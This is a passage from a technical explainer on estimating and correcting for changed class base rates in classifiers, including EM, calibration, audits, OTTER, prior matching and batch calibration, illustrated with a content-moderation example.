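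The formula requires the new base rate, which is unknown. If we had the corrected probabilities, we could average them to get the base rate, since a calibrated model's average probability equals it. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) based a method on this circular dependence in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. Saerens and Decaestecker (2022) recall in *The old EM algorithm for quantification learning* that they came to the problem while trying to classify pixels in satellite images by type of land cover.

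### The EM algorithm

The method is an instance of *expectation–maximization* (EM), a general procedure for estimating a quantity when part of the data, here the labels, is hidden. The operator starts with the old base rate as a first guess and uses the reweighting formula to correct every message's probability for the current guess. The operator then averages the corrected probabilities to get the next guess, and repeats both steps until the guess no longer changes.

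In case A, with a large number of messages, the rounds go like this:

| Round | Base rate assumed | Corrected probability of a message first given 0.50 | Average over all messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 0.50 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 0.39 | 5.0% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 0.32 | 4.0% |
| 4 | 4.0% | 0.27 | 3.4% |
| Final | 2.0% | 0.16 | 2.0% |

Each round makes the observed scores more likely under the assumed base rate. Saerens and colleagues warned that the procedure might stop at a local maximum, an estimate better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) proved in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that this cannot happen, because the likelihood is concave and has no lesser peaks.

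Saerens and colleagues tested EM on artificial data. They trained a neural network on equal numbers of two classes and applied it to samples of 1,000 cases with other proportions. When the true rate was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% on average and adjusted count estimated 18.1%. When it was 20%, the estimates were 21.4% and 24.2%. The EM estimate improved classification even when it was imprecise. With a true rate of 10%, the network labelled 90.1% of cases correctly before correction, 93.6% after correction with the EM estimate, and 94.0% after correction with the true rate.

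They also proposed a significance test for whether the base rate has changed. It compares the likelihood of the new data under the old rate and under the estimated one. In ten runs at each proportion, the test detected every real change and raised no false alarm when the proportion stayed at 50%. These data were designed to contain only prior shift. In case B, EM settles at about 1.9%, close to the adjusted-count estimate, and with enough messages the test would falsely detect a change in the base rate.

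### Why EM needs calibrated probabilities

EM treats the model's probabilities as calibrated. A model trained on two equally common classes might give only two scores and classify 80% of each class correctly. Its calibrated probabilities would be 0.8 and 0.2, but neural networks are often overconfident, so it might output 0.95 and 0.05 instead.

If the share of harmful messages falls from 50% to 30%, the model gives the high score to 38% of messages (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2). With calibrated probabilities, EM would settle at 30%. The overconfident probabilities in effect imply a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%, so EM settles at (0.38 − 0.05) / 0.90, or 37%, and captures only two thirds of the change. Garg and colleagues analyse a similar model and show that the error is proportional to both the miscalibration and the size of the shift, so the estimate is worst after large shifts,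 when the operator most needs it. They also prove that EM's estimate converges to the truth as data accumulate if the model is calibrated on the old data and its probabilities distinguish the classes well enough for the confusion-matrix equations to have a single solution.

The usual remedy is to recalibrate the model on labelled data not used in training. The popular method of *temperature scaling* divides the model's raw outputs by a single number before converting them into probabilities, which makes an overconfident model's probabilities less extreme. Alexandari and colleagues found that this can leave a class's average probability too high or too low, so they added a separate constant for each class to correct it. With this addition, EM did better than Black Box Shift Estimation on standard image datasets and on photographs of diabetic eye disease, whereas it had done worse without any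 recalibration.

Alexandari and colleagues also calculated the old base rate differently. They averaged the model's probabilities on old data, whereas Saerens and colleagues had counted labels. If the two figures differ, starting from the label count makes EM estimate that the base rate has changed even when it hasn't.

EM's advantage over adjusted count comes from using each case's score rather than only its predicted label. Garg and colleagues show that Black Box Shift Estimation is roughly EM with very coarse calibration, in which every case with the same predicted label gets the same probability. A message just above the threshold then counts as much as one that is almost certainly harmful. In their experiments, EM with finer calibration had a mean squared error 2 to 10 times lower, depending on the size of the shift.

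This precision requires more of the model to be right. Adjusted count needs only two error rates, which the operator can measure directly, and it works with a badly calibrated model as long as those rates still hold.

### Which method suits which change

Moreo proves that quantification, calibration and predicting a model's accuracy on unlabelled data are equivalent, in the sense that a perfect solution to one would solve the other two. For instance, someone with a perfect quantifier could apply it separately to each group of messages that share a score, and the share of harmful messages in each group would be the calibrated probability for that score. They could then use these probabilities to calculate how many of the model's decisions are right. A method that found the base rate after any kind of change in the data would therefore also give the model's accuracy on unlabelled data. No method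 can do this, so practical methods assume a particular kind of change.

To find out how much the assumption matters, Moreo tested the same methods under two kinds of shift. For prior shift, he used ten datasets and four types of classifier, and drew test samples of 250 cases with base rates from 0% to 100%. The methods designed for prior shift were clearly best. On a dataset with 2.1% positives, classify and count with a logistic regression missed the true rate by 34 percentage points on average. EM missed it by 4.5 points, and a version of adjusted count that averages probabilities instead of counting flags missed it by 3.4.

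EM could still fail badly when the classifier's probabilities were poor. With naive Bayes, a simple classifier known for bad calibration, EM's average error on one dataset was 51 points, no better than classify and count, and recalibration did not help. The version of adjusted count tested was still off by 34 points there. Since the samples covered all base rates evenly, only about one in a hundred had a rate below 1%, so the experiment provides little evidence about quantifying rare harms.

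For covariate shift, he trained language models to recognize positive reviews on one website and tested them on samples with a growing share of reviews from another. Classify and count tended to beat adjusted count and EM. The best method on these samples, which recalibrates the model specifically for covariate shift, had the worst average rank under prior shift. The ranking of the methods under one shift was nearly the reverse of their ranking under the other.

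All three review datasets contain equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so the base rate hardly moved while the texts changed. The experiment is therefore a real counterpart of case B, in which methods designed for prior shift treated the change of website as a change in the base rate. The stable base rate also favours any method whose estimates stay near the old rate. Always answering 50%, regardless of the data, would have been off by only about 2.5 points on average, which is the chance variation in samples of 250. An assumed rate can be more accurate than an estimate from thousands of unlabelled cases if it happens to be right and the scores have drifted.

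### Ranges instead of single figures

An operator who plans to act on an estimate should know how uncertain it is. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch, 2025) introduces a method for measuring this uncertainty, called Precise Quantifier. One application is the spread of drug resistance in a virus. Laboratories can sequence many samples but test only a few for resistance, so a model predicts resistance from the sequence.

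Precise Quantifier sorts old labelled cases into bins by score and counts how many cases of each class fall into each bin. It assumes that new cases of each class fall into the bins in the same proportions. It then uses the number of new cases in each bin to calculate a probability distribution over base rates, treating the bin proportions as uncertain because the labelled sample is finite. The user can take, say, the central 90% of this distribution as a range for the base rate.

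A useful range must be narrow and contain the true rate as often as stated. Igiraneza and colleagues tested their method in simulations and on real data, including HIV sequences and product reviews. They found that their ranges contained the true rate as often as stated, and became narrower than those of existing methods as the classifier improved and as the labelled sample grew relative to the unlabelled one.

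Precise Quantifier works only with two classes. *Geometry-Aware Bayesian Quantification via Compositional Data Analysis* (Moreo, González and del Coz, 2026) handles many classes by replacing the bins with smooth curves fitted to the full set of class probabilities. On 42 datasets with 2 to 100 classes, this method was competitive with the best existing ones. Because the fitted curves may be wrong, the method includes a single setting, chosen on held-out data, that can reduce the influence of the new cases and so widen the range.

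These ranges describe the uncertainty that remains if the assumption about the shift holds. In case B, with 10,000 messages and error rates known exactly from old data, a 95% range around the adjusted count estimate would run from about 1.0% to 2.6%, far below the true rate of 10%. More unlabelled messages would narrow the range without moving it towards the true rate. Using held-out data from before the change to decide how much to widen the range would not solve this either, because those data contain no drift.

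### Pulling the estimate towards an assumed rate

An operator may have a reasonable idea of the base rate before looking at any new messages. Bayesian methods can combine this assumed rate, q, with the data. They commonly express it as a *Dirichlet distribution*, a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to one, with a parameter α for each class. Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, show how it enters EM. The first step stays the same. In the second, the new base rate of a class is

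(α − 1 + sum of the class's corrected probabilities) / (sum of α − 1 over all classes + number of messages)

So α − 1 works like a number of imaginary labelled cases added to the real ones. An operator who assumes a rate of 10% and wants to give it the weight of 1,000 messages adds 100 imaginary harmful messages and 900 harmless ones.

The imaginary cases have more influence than their number suggests. Suppose the operator has 10,000 new messages in case A, where the true rate is 2%. If all of them were labelled, adding the imaginary cases would raise the estimate to 300 out of 11,000, or 2.7%. Without labels, EM converges to 4.0%. An unlabelled message carries much less information about the base rate than a labelled one because its class is often uncertain, while the imaginary cases count as if their labels were certain.

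In case B, the same assumption raises the estimate from 1.9% to 3.6%. This is closer to the true rate of 10%, which the assumption matches, but still far below it. The estimate is also close to the 4.0% from case A, so the operator still cannot tell the two changes apart. Giving the assumed rate more weight would make the estimate more accurate in case B but less accurate in case A.

The operator therefore has to justify the choice of α from outside the unlabelled data. One source is an earlier audit. If reviewers found 20 harmful messages among 1,000, the operator can add 20 to the harmful count and 980 to the harmless count, scaling both numbers down if the audit is old. Research on images commonly uses a symmetric prior, which gives every class the same α. Sipka and colleagues found that a symmetric prior improved their estimates when the true distribution was spread over many classes.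 In a moderation system with two classes, it would pull the estimated rate of harmful messages towards 50%, which is almost certainly wrong.

Hu and Barria let the α values change during estimation. In their simplified update, each α is proportional to the current estimate for its class, so the prior follows the data and is no longer an independent belief about the rates. On image datasets with 100 or more classes, the difference between their estimated and true distributions was up to 40% smaller than with earlier methods. Their results are for problems with many rare classes and heavily unbalanced training data, and don't show that an operator's own assumption about a rate would help.

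### Rates that keep moving

The methods so far assume that the base rate is constant within a batch of new messages. But spam comes in waves, and flu is common in winter and rare in summer. *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) studies how a model can adapt to a changing rate when cases arrive one at a time and their labels are never revealed.

They start by applying adjusted count to a single case. In the two-curve example, a flagged message counts as a flag rate of 100% and gives an estimate of (1 − 0.043) / 0.569, or 168%. An unflagged message gives −7.6%. Neither figure makes sense alone, but under prior shift the average of these estimates over many messages is the true base rate. In case A, where the model flags 5.5% of messages, this average is 2%.

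The remaining question is how many past messages to average. Averaging all of them, which Wu and colleagues call Follow The History, reduces noise but responds slowly when the rate changes after a long stable period. A fixed window uses only the most recent messages. In case A, a window of 100 has a standard error of 4 percentage points, twice the base rate. A window of 10,000 reduces this to 0.4 points, but it mixes old and new rates for 10,000 messages after a change. If the rate rises and falls in a regular cycle and the window is exactly one cycle long, the average never changes. In the experiments, fixed windows were sometimes the best method, but they performed inconsistently.

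*Online gradient descent* does not require choosing a window. It reweights the model's probabilities using a set of assumed base rates, and after each new case it adjusts those rates by a small step that should reduce the expected number of errors. The step size determines how quickly old cases lose their influence. Wu and colleagues tested the methods on images with simulated shifts and on research papers whose subject areas changed in popularity over the years. Online gradient descent had the best average accuracy across a variety of shifts.

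Follow The History and online gradient descent both come with a proof that, over time, their average error will be at most slightly higher than that of the best fixed set of base rates chosen in hindsight. This guarantee can be weak when the base rate moves a lot, because even the best fixed set may then perform poorly. The proof also assumes that only the base rate changes.

EM can also run online. Hu and Barria replace the average over the whole batch with a running average updated after each case, so a small device can do the calculation without storing past data. They find the same trade-off between speed and precision, since an estimate that adapts quickly is also noisier. With any of these methods, slow score drift looks like a slow change in the base rate, so the system will adjust to it message by message without raising an alarm.

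### Random audits

An audit needs no assumption about how the messages or scores have changed. Reviewers label a random sample of current messages, and the share they find harmful estimates the base rate. In the two-curve example, 200 labels are usually enough to tell the two changes apart. The operator should expect about 4 harmful messages in case A and 20 in case B, and random variation in the sample is rarely large enough to close that gap.

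Rare harms make audits expensive, because the precision depends mainly on how many harmful messages the sample contains. For n labels, the standard error as a fraction of the base rate is

√((1 − π) / (nπ))

which for a rare class is about one divided by the square root of the expected number of harmful messages. At a base rate of 0.05%, 10,000 labels yield about five, and the relative standard error is 45%. If reviewers find exactly five, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.016% to 0.117%, a sevenfold range. Reducing the relative standard error to 10% takes about 100 harmful messages and therefore about 200,000 labels. At a base rate of 2%, the same precision takes 4,900. Platforms that publish prevalence figures for rare violations face the same arithmetic.

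Unlabelled data don't easily solve this problem. At a base rate of 0.05%, the threshold of 0.715 in the two-curve example flags 4.35% of messages, compared with 4.32% if none were harmful. Measuring that difference to within 10% would take about 50 million unlabelled messages. Measuring the false-positive rate just as precisely would take tens of millions of labelled innocent messages. A higher threshold would reduce these numbers, but adjusted count still works poorly when false positives far outnumber true cases.

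The model's scores can still reduce the number of labels an audit needs. Reviewers can label a larger share of the high-scoring messages than of the others, and the operator then weights each group by its share of the traffic. The estimate remains unbiased even if the scores have drifted, provided that reviewers sample every group at random. The reduction depends on how well the model ranks messages. Suppose the base rate is 0.05% and the top 1% of scores contains half of all harmful messages. The best division of 10,000 labels between the top 1% and the rest reduces the relative standard error from 45% to about 35%. If the top 1% contains nine tenths of the harmful messages, the error falls to about 18%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring messages, where each harmful one that reviewers find represents thousands that they did not see.

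Reviewers also make mistakes, and at low base rates their false positives matter most. If they catch every harmful message but wrongly mark one innocent message in 1,000, an audit at a true rate of 0.05% will report about 0.15%. Adjusted count could correct this, but the operator would have to know the reviewers' false-positive rate to within 0.005 percentage points to get a result within 10% of the true rate. It is more practical to have more experienced colleagues check every message the reviewers mark as harmful, since there will be only about 15 in an audit of 10,000.

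## Adjusting a finished model's outputs to a target distribution

An operator can apply an assumed rate without retraining the model by changing how the system turns scores into decisions. The operator can move the threshold until the assumed share of cases lies above it, multiply each class's probability by a fitted weight, or label a whole batch of cases together. All three methods work on unlabelled data, but the target rate has to come from another source.

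### Moving the threshold

To flag 3% of a day's 10,000 messages, the system sorts them by score and flags the top 300. The threshold is the 97th percentile of that day's scores. In general, to flag a share q of messages, the threshold is the 1 − q quantile. Only the order of the scores matters, so they don't have to be calibrated.

A live system can't wait until the end of the day to rank that day's messages by score, but it can set the threshold using earlier messages. The flag rate then misses its target slightly, even if the traffic hasn't changed. For a target of 3%, the typical error is 0.17 percentage points with a threshold based on 10,000 earlier scores and 0.54 points with one based on 1,000.

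Tied scores can make the target unreachable with a threshold alone. If a language model rates the harm of 10,000 messages from 1 to 10 and gives 600 of them a 9 and none a 10, a threshold can flag either no messages or at least 6% of them. To flag 3%, the system would have to choose among the tied messages at random or use a second criterion.

### One weight per class

*Prior matching* works on probabilities instead of ranks. Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023) developed it in *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers* for language models that classify a text by choosing between label words such as "good" and "bad". These models may favour a word because it is common. The method uses the reweighting formula for prior shift, but replaces the ratio of new to old base rates with a weight for each class, fitted so that the average new probability of each class equals its target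 share. Fitting the weights requires the target and the unlabelled cases, but not the base rate in the training data.

Prior matching imposes a soft constraint. In case B of the two-curve example, where every score has dropped by 0.5, the model's probabilities average 5.7% although 10% of messages are harmful. With a target of 10%, prior matching multiplies the odds of harm by 2.72. This brings the average back to 10% and corrects every individual probability, because the drop had divided all the odds by 2.72. The system then flags the 6.2% of messages that are more likely harmful than innocent, as the best classifier would. In case A, where the base rate has fallen to 2%, a target of 2% would again produce the right probabilities, but the outdated target of 10% would raise the model's probabilities when they should fall.

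Liusie and colleagues tested the method on FlanT5, a language model from 2022, with many combinations of prompts and label words. They assumed all classes were equally common. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, average accuracy rose from 45.2% to 78.5%. Weights chosen with the true labels reached 79.4%. This gap was at most one point on five of the six datasets, but 3.2 points on QQP, which asks whether two questions are duplicates. Only about 37% of QQP pairs are duplicates, so the assumption of equal classes was wrong there, which may explain the larger gap.

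### Assigning a whole batch

*OTTER* (Shin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) imposes a hard constraint on any number of classes. It uses *optimal transport*, the mathematics of moving quantities from given sources to given destinations at the lowest total cost. The sources are the cases in a batch, and the destinations are the classes, each of which receives its target share of the cases. The cost of assigning a case to a class is the negative logarithm of the model's probability for that class, so the lowest-cost assignment has the highest product of probabilities among all those that meet the target shares.

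Their example has two items and two classes. The model gives item 1 probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, and item 2 probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. Taken separately, both items go to class 2. If the target is one item per class, there are two possible assignments:

| Item 1 | Item 2 | Product of probabilities | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | Class 2 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 1.02 |
| Class 2 | Class 1 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 2.81 |

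OTTER picks the first, which is correct in the example because item 1 belongs to class 1. If both items had belonged to class 2, the original labels would have been right and the quota would have forced an error.

With two classes, OTTER gives the same result as a quantile threshold, labeling the messages with the highest odds of harm as harmful until the quota is filled. With more classes, it in effect multiplies each class's probability by a weight and picks the class with the largest product, as prior matching does. But OTTER chooses the weights so that the final labels match the target, while prior matching chooses them so that the average probabilities match it.

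Such weights can correct a model's general preference for one class, but they cannot fix a model that confuses the classes. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) argues that, in language models, correcting the label prior shifts the decision boundary but cannot rotate it.

### What the theorem requires

Shin and colleagues state a theorem that, under prior shift, OTTER makes the same predictions as the best possible classifier if the model is calibrated on its training data and OTTER receives the true label distribution of the new data.

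The first half of the proof shows that OTTER doesn't need the old base rates. A change of base rates multiplies each probability by two factors, one that depends only on the class and one that depends only on the case. Because the costs are logarithms, these factors become amounts added to the costs. Every permitted assignment puts the same number of cases in each class and uses each case once, so the added amounts have the same total for every assignment, and the assignment with the lowest total cost stays the same. This is useful for models trained on web data, because nobody knows the original class shares.

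The second half assumes that the target distribution equals the shares of labels that the best classifier would predict, but the theorem refers to the true label distribution, which generally differs. In the two-curve example, the best classifier's share is 6.2% and the true share is 10%, so using OTTER with the true distribution causes the same extra errors as any other hard match to the base rate. The theorem holds as stated only where the two distributions match, for example when the classes hardly overlap.

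Shin and colleagues checked the theorem in a simulation with the same two bell curves used here and found that prior shift did not affect OTTER. With these curves, the loss from using the true base rate never exceeds about 0.8 percentage points, which is easy to overlook on a graph. Given enough data, prior matching with two classes does have the property stated in the theorem for OTTER. A calibrated model's average probability equals the base rate, so the correct weight meets the target, and no other weight does.

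A second theorem limits how far OTTER's assignment can move when the target distribution and the model's probabilities are somewhat wrong. The limit grows with the error in the target, the error in the costs, and a term for how far the solution to the distorted problem is from solving the true one. These are multiplied by a constant that is finite but hard to calculate, so an operator can't use the theorem to predict how many labels a given mistake will change. The error floor is more informative, because the minimum share of wrong labels equals the total variation distance between the target and the true shares. When Shin and colleagues deliberately distorted the targets for real datasets, accuracy generally fell in proportion to the distortion.

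### True and estimated targets

OTTER's main experiments used models that were already old in 2024: CLIP, an image model from 2021, on 17 image datasets, and BERT, a text model from 2018, on four text datasets. With the true distribution as the target, accuracy rose on all 21 datasets, by an average of 4.8 percentage points for images and 15.5 for text.

The researchers also estimated the distribution with Black Box Shift Estimation, using ten labelled examples per class. The last column of this table follows from the error floor:

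| Dataset | Accuracy without OTTER | With true shares | With estimated shares | Error in the estimate | Highest possible accuracy with that estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 48.4% | 81.4% | 55.8% | 37% | 63% |
| Amazon (reviews) | 74.0% | 91.7% | 89.1% | 9% | 91% |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 79.8% | 88.7% | 80.7% | 13% | 87% |
| Oxford-IIIT-Pet (breeds) | 83.8% | 88.8% | 71.4% | 22% | 78% |
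| SUN397 (scenes) | 47.1% | 54.1% | 25.6% | 50% | 50% |

The estimated shares raised accuracy on all four text datasets but lowered it on 13 of the 17 image datasets. For pet breeds, the estimate was so far off that even a perfect model forced to match it would have been less accurate than CLIP was without a quota. The breeds are almost equally common in the data, so assuming equal shares would have been much more accurate. About half of the image datasets have classes of equal or nearly equal size because their creators chose them that way, and an operator can't count on that outside a benchmark.

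Training a classifier on the ten labels per class often gave higher accuracy than using them to estimate the class shares. On DTD, a dataset of textures, estimating the shares reduced accuracy from 39.0% to 31.2%, while training a simple classifier on CLIP's features with the same labels raised it to 58.6%.

The gain on CivilComments is also less impressive than it looks, because nearly all of the improvement from 48.4% to 81.4% accuracy came from knowing how many comments to flag, and very little from BERT's ability to tell which ones were toxic. About 10.8% of the comments in that dataset are toxic, so a system that called every comment harmless would be right 89% of the time, more often than OTTER. Because OTTER's quota equalled the base rate, its 18.6% error rate must split evenly into 9.3% misses and 9.3% false positives. Correct flags then make up only 1.5% of all comments, a precision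 of about 14%. Flagging the same number of comments at random would have given a precision of 10.8% and an accuracy of 80.7%.

In the OTTER paper, prior matching did poorly on many datasets. On Caltech256, accuracy fell from 79.8% to 9.5% even when it used the true class shares. Shin and colleagues attribute this to the search for the weights, which was very sensitive to its settings, and write that prior matching is as effective as OTTER when properly optimized. The search is much easier with two or three classes, as in the experiments by Liusie and colleagues.

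*Disentangling Marginal Capacity from Geometry in Optimal-Transport Label Transfer* (Khodabandeh Yalabadi, Dehghani Amirabad and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of the target on unevenly distributed data. The study used optimal transport to carry cell-type labels from one kind of genetic measurement to another. By default, every labelled cell has the same weight, which pushes the new labels towards the class shares of the old dataset, so those shares act as a target even though nobody chose them as one.

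Because of the default target, the system found only 5% of endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, although it was correct every time it used that label. The largest class had a recall of 95% and a precision of 19%. In 30 of 33 cases where a class's quota was too small, most of its misplaced cells went to the largest class, and never to the most similar one. The system also assigned high confidence to these errors, so an operator could not easily find them by looking for uncertain labels.

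With the true shares as the target, the proportion of correctly labelled cells rose from 39% to 72%. The best estimate of those shares from unlabelled data achieved 69% of that gain, while Black Box Shift Estimation achieved less than a fifth. Equal shares also helped on this dataset, but on another they reduced the proportion of correct labels from 48% to 35%, because recall for the largest class fell from 47% to 7%. As a control, assigning the true shares to the wrong classes gave worse results than the default.

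### Answer letters

Multiple-choice questions are a rare case in which an operator can make a uniform target true. Language models tend to prefer certain answer letters. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) gave models 1,000 exam questions in which each of the letters A to D was correct 250 times. Llama-30B, an open model, chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. Its accuracy on the full benchmark was 53.1%, but rose to 68.2% when the researchers moved every correct answer to A and fell to 41.2% when they moved them all to D.

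A model might prefer an option's letter or its position in the list. Removing the letters greatly reduced the bias in most models, while shuffling the letters and leaving the options in place hardly changed it. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the letters were a main cause, although some models also preferred certain positions. Telling GPT-3.5 that the options were in random order did not help.

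Shuffling the options at random makes each letter equally likely to be correct, whatever the questions are about. Shin and colleagues therefore applied OTTER with an equal share for each letter. Accuracy on one set of science questions rose from 36.0% to 45.5% for Llama-2-7b, which had a strong bias, and hardly changed for Llama-2-13b, which had a weaker one.

However, shuffling gives each letter an equal share of the correct answers only on average. Among four shuffled questions, the chance that each letter is correct exactly once is 9%. A large batch comes much closer to equal shares, but Zheng and colleagues avoid the quota. They ask the model the same question several times, rotating the options so that each appears once under every letter, and average the probabilities. This cancels the model's letter preference for each question separately, but takes four times as much computation when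 there are four options. Their other method, PriDe, needs less computation because it rotates the options in only a small share of the questions, such as 5%. It uses these to estimate the model's preference for each letter, then divides that preference out of the probabilities for the remaining questions.

### When equal shares are only an assumption

Nobody can shuffle the true labels of messages, so methods for other classification tasks must assume what unbiased outputs look like. *Contextual calibration*, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces the text with a meaningless input such as "N/A" and records the probability of each label. It then divides the model's probabilities for real texts by those probabilities. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this assumes an input without content should make all labels equally likely. The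 model's preference among labels also depends on the prompt, so *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) makes a separate "N/A" measurement for each order in which the prompt lists the labels.

The meaningless input can itself suggest an answer. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports an example from QNLI, a task about whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. When both the question and the sentence were replaced with "N/A", the model tended to treat them as matching. Contextual calibration then overcorrected, and the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S fell from 81.2% to 56.9%.

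Their own method, *batch calibration*, uses real texts instead. It averages the model's log-probability for each label over a batch and subtracts that average from each text's log-probability for that label. Average accuracy over 13 tasks rose from 66.2% to 74.4% for PaLM 2-S and from 75.2% to 81.1% for the larger PaLM 2-L.

With two labels, batch calibration flags every message whose log-odds of harm are above the batch average. This is reasonable if about half the messages are harmful. The table below compares the methods in case B of the two-curve example, where 10% are harmful. The quantile threshold and prior matching use the correct target of 10%, and the methods in the other two rows flag messages with a calculated probability of harm above 50%.

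| Method | Flagged | Recall | Precision | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3.2% | 27% | 87% | 7.7% |
| Quantile threshold or OTTER | 10.0% | 61% | 61% | 7.8% |
| Prior matching | 6.2% | 46% | 74% | 7.0% |
| Batch calibration | 47.5% | 96% | 20% | 38.2% |

Batch calibration removes the score drift completely, but it also removes the information that harmful messages are rare. Prior matching with a target of equal shares would do the same and flag about 49% of messages.

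The experiments by Zhou and colleagues contain milder examples. Batch calibration reduced PaLM 2-L's accuracy from 82.6% to 79.6% on QQP and from 73.2% to 70.4% on MRPC, a similar dataset in which about two thirds of the sentence pairs are paraphrases. It raised PaLM 2-S's accuracy on both, so a correction with the wrong target can still help a model with a strong enough bias. Using labelled examples to choose the strength of the correction added only one point on average for PaLM 2-S, but almost six on MRPC.

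Recent tests give mixed results, even on data where the classes are equally common. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, studied five models that often gave the same answer to every query. When the two permitted answers were "circle" and "square", for example, all five almost always chose "circle". Of 45 such failures, contextual calibration repaired 16. Batch calibration balanced the answers in all 45 but restored accuracy in only 36. In the other nine, the answers came out in the right proportions but were useless because the centred scores contained no information about the query.

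In *TriCalRAG*, Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) asked models to find faults in computer logs. Exactly half of the cases contained faults, but neither contextual nor batch calibration consistently brought the share of predicted faults closer to half.

In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) tested seven models on two image-safety datasets, in which 38% and 43% of cases were unsafe. Batch calibration improved log loss, a measure of the quality of probabilities, in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and dataset, but it improved calibration error in only 5. Averaging the scores from 15 rewordings of the prompt gave a lower log loss than batch calibration in all 14. Averaging requires more queries but no assumption about the share of unsafe images.

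These three tests provide little evidence about rare classes. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) examines how imbalanced data affects TabPFN, a model that classifies rows of a table after reading labelled examples. TabPFN was well calibrated when the examples were balanced, but favoured the majority class more as the imbalance grew. The paper concludes that moving the decision threshold can be enough to correct this, since the model's only fault was a general bias towards the majority class.

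An operator also can't assume that a correction learned in one setting will work in another. *RBCorr* (2026) presents a similar method for language models and tests this. Corrections transferred successfully in 22% of dataset pairs, and in only 10% of pairs of models or prompts. An operator who changes the prompt therefore has reason to fit the weights again.

### Depending on the rest of the batch

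Under a quota of 300 flags a day, the 300th-ranked message loses its flag if one more message with a higher score arrives, even though its text and score haven't changed. OTTER and batch calibration also make a message's outcome depend on the rest of the batch, and so does prior matching if the operator refits the weights for every batch. If a user appeals against a flag, the operator would have to reconstruct the batch, because rechecking the message alone can't settle the appeal.

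Small batches make this worse, because their true shares vary by chance. If 2% of messages are harmful, a batch of 100 contains exactly two harmful messages only 27% of the time, and none 13% of the time. A perfect ranker that must flag two messages in every batch would average about 1.1 errors per 100 messages, even though that quota matches the base rate. With batches of 10,000, the average falls to 0.11 per 100. Zhou and colleagues found that about ten unlabelled texts were enough for batch calibration to work well on their tasks. In a moderation queue with a base rate of 2%, ten messages usually include no harmful ones, but the method would still flag about half of the ten.

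People can also exploit the dependence. Suppose someone adds 300 decoy messages with very high scores to the queue of 10,000. A 3% quota now allows 309 flags, but the decoys use up 300, leaving only 9 for all the other messages.

The operator can avoid these problems by fitting the threshold or weights on one large reference batch and keeping them fixed. Shin and colleagues do this in a variant called R-OTTER, which learns one weight per class from OTTER's labels for a separate set of images. It can then label each new image independently of the others. R-OTTER was less accurate than OTTER on all 17 image datasets, and less accurate than the uncorrected model on 8 of them. Fixed weights don't guarantee the output rate, and they go out of date when the scores drift.

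Zhou and colleagues suggest a compromise for batch calibration, a running average that includes each new batch as it arrives. The influence of any single batch shrinks over time, so later decisions depend less on which other messages are in the same batch. But two people who send the same message at different times can still get different results, and after many batches the average adjusts slowly to a change in the scores.

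## Building an assumed rate into training and adaptation

The corrections so far change only how the system turns the model's scores into decisions. An operator who can retrain the model can also use the assumed rate as a training signal. Doing so can change which messages get high scores, so a wrong rate can do lasting damage.

### A penalty on the average prediction

Suppose a team has a few labelled messages, many unlabelled ones, and a belief that a share q of them is harmful. Mann and McCallum (2007), in *Simple, Robust, Scalable Semi-supervised Learning via Expectation Regularization*, train on all of this at once. With two classes, their method minimizes

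loss = error on labelled messages + λ × [q ln(q/p̄) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p̄))]

Here p̄ is the model's average predicted probability of harm over the unlabelled messages, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The bracketed term is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when p̄ equals q and grows as the two move apart, so the penalty is a soft constraint.

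Training proceeds in small steps against the gradient of the loss. For an unlabelled message with predicted probability p, the derivative of the penalty with respect to the message's log-odds of harm is

(λ/n) × (p̄ − q)/(p̄(1 − p̄)) × p(1 − p)

where n is the number of unlabelled messages. The middle factor is the same for every message. If the average is too low, this factor is negative and each step pushes all the log-odds up. The last factor is 0.25 for a borderline message with p = 0.5, but only about 0.01 when p is 0.01 or 0.99. A borderline message therefore gets a push about 25 times as strong as one the model is sure about.

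A true label would push the model's estimated probability of harm up for a borderline harmful message and down for a borderline innocent one, whereas the penalty pushes both in the same direction. The penalty also does little to correct confident mistakes. If the model gives a harmful message a probability of 0.01, a label would push that estimate up almost as hard as a label can, but the penalty would hardly move it.

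As with prior matching, a target of 10% moves the probabilities in the right direction in case B of the two-curve example, where the scores have dropped, but in the wrong direction in case A, where harmful messages have become rarer.

The pushes act on parameters that many messages share. If a word occurs in many borderline messages, its weight changes a lot, which also moves the scores of other messages that contain it. If training could change only the model's constant term, meeting the target would multiply all the odds by the same factor, as prior matching does.

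The model can also meet the target uselessly, by giving every message a probability of exactly q. Mann and McCallum saw this happen with three classes, when every case got the probabilities 50%, 35% and 15%, and therefore the same label. They countered it by sharpening each prediction.

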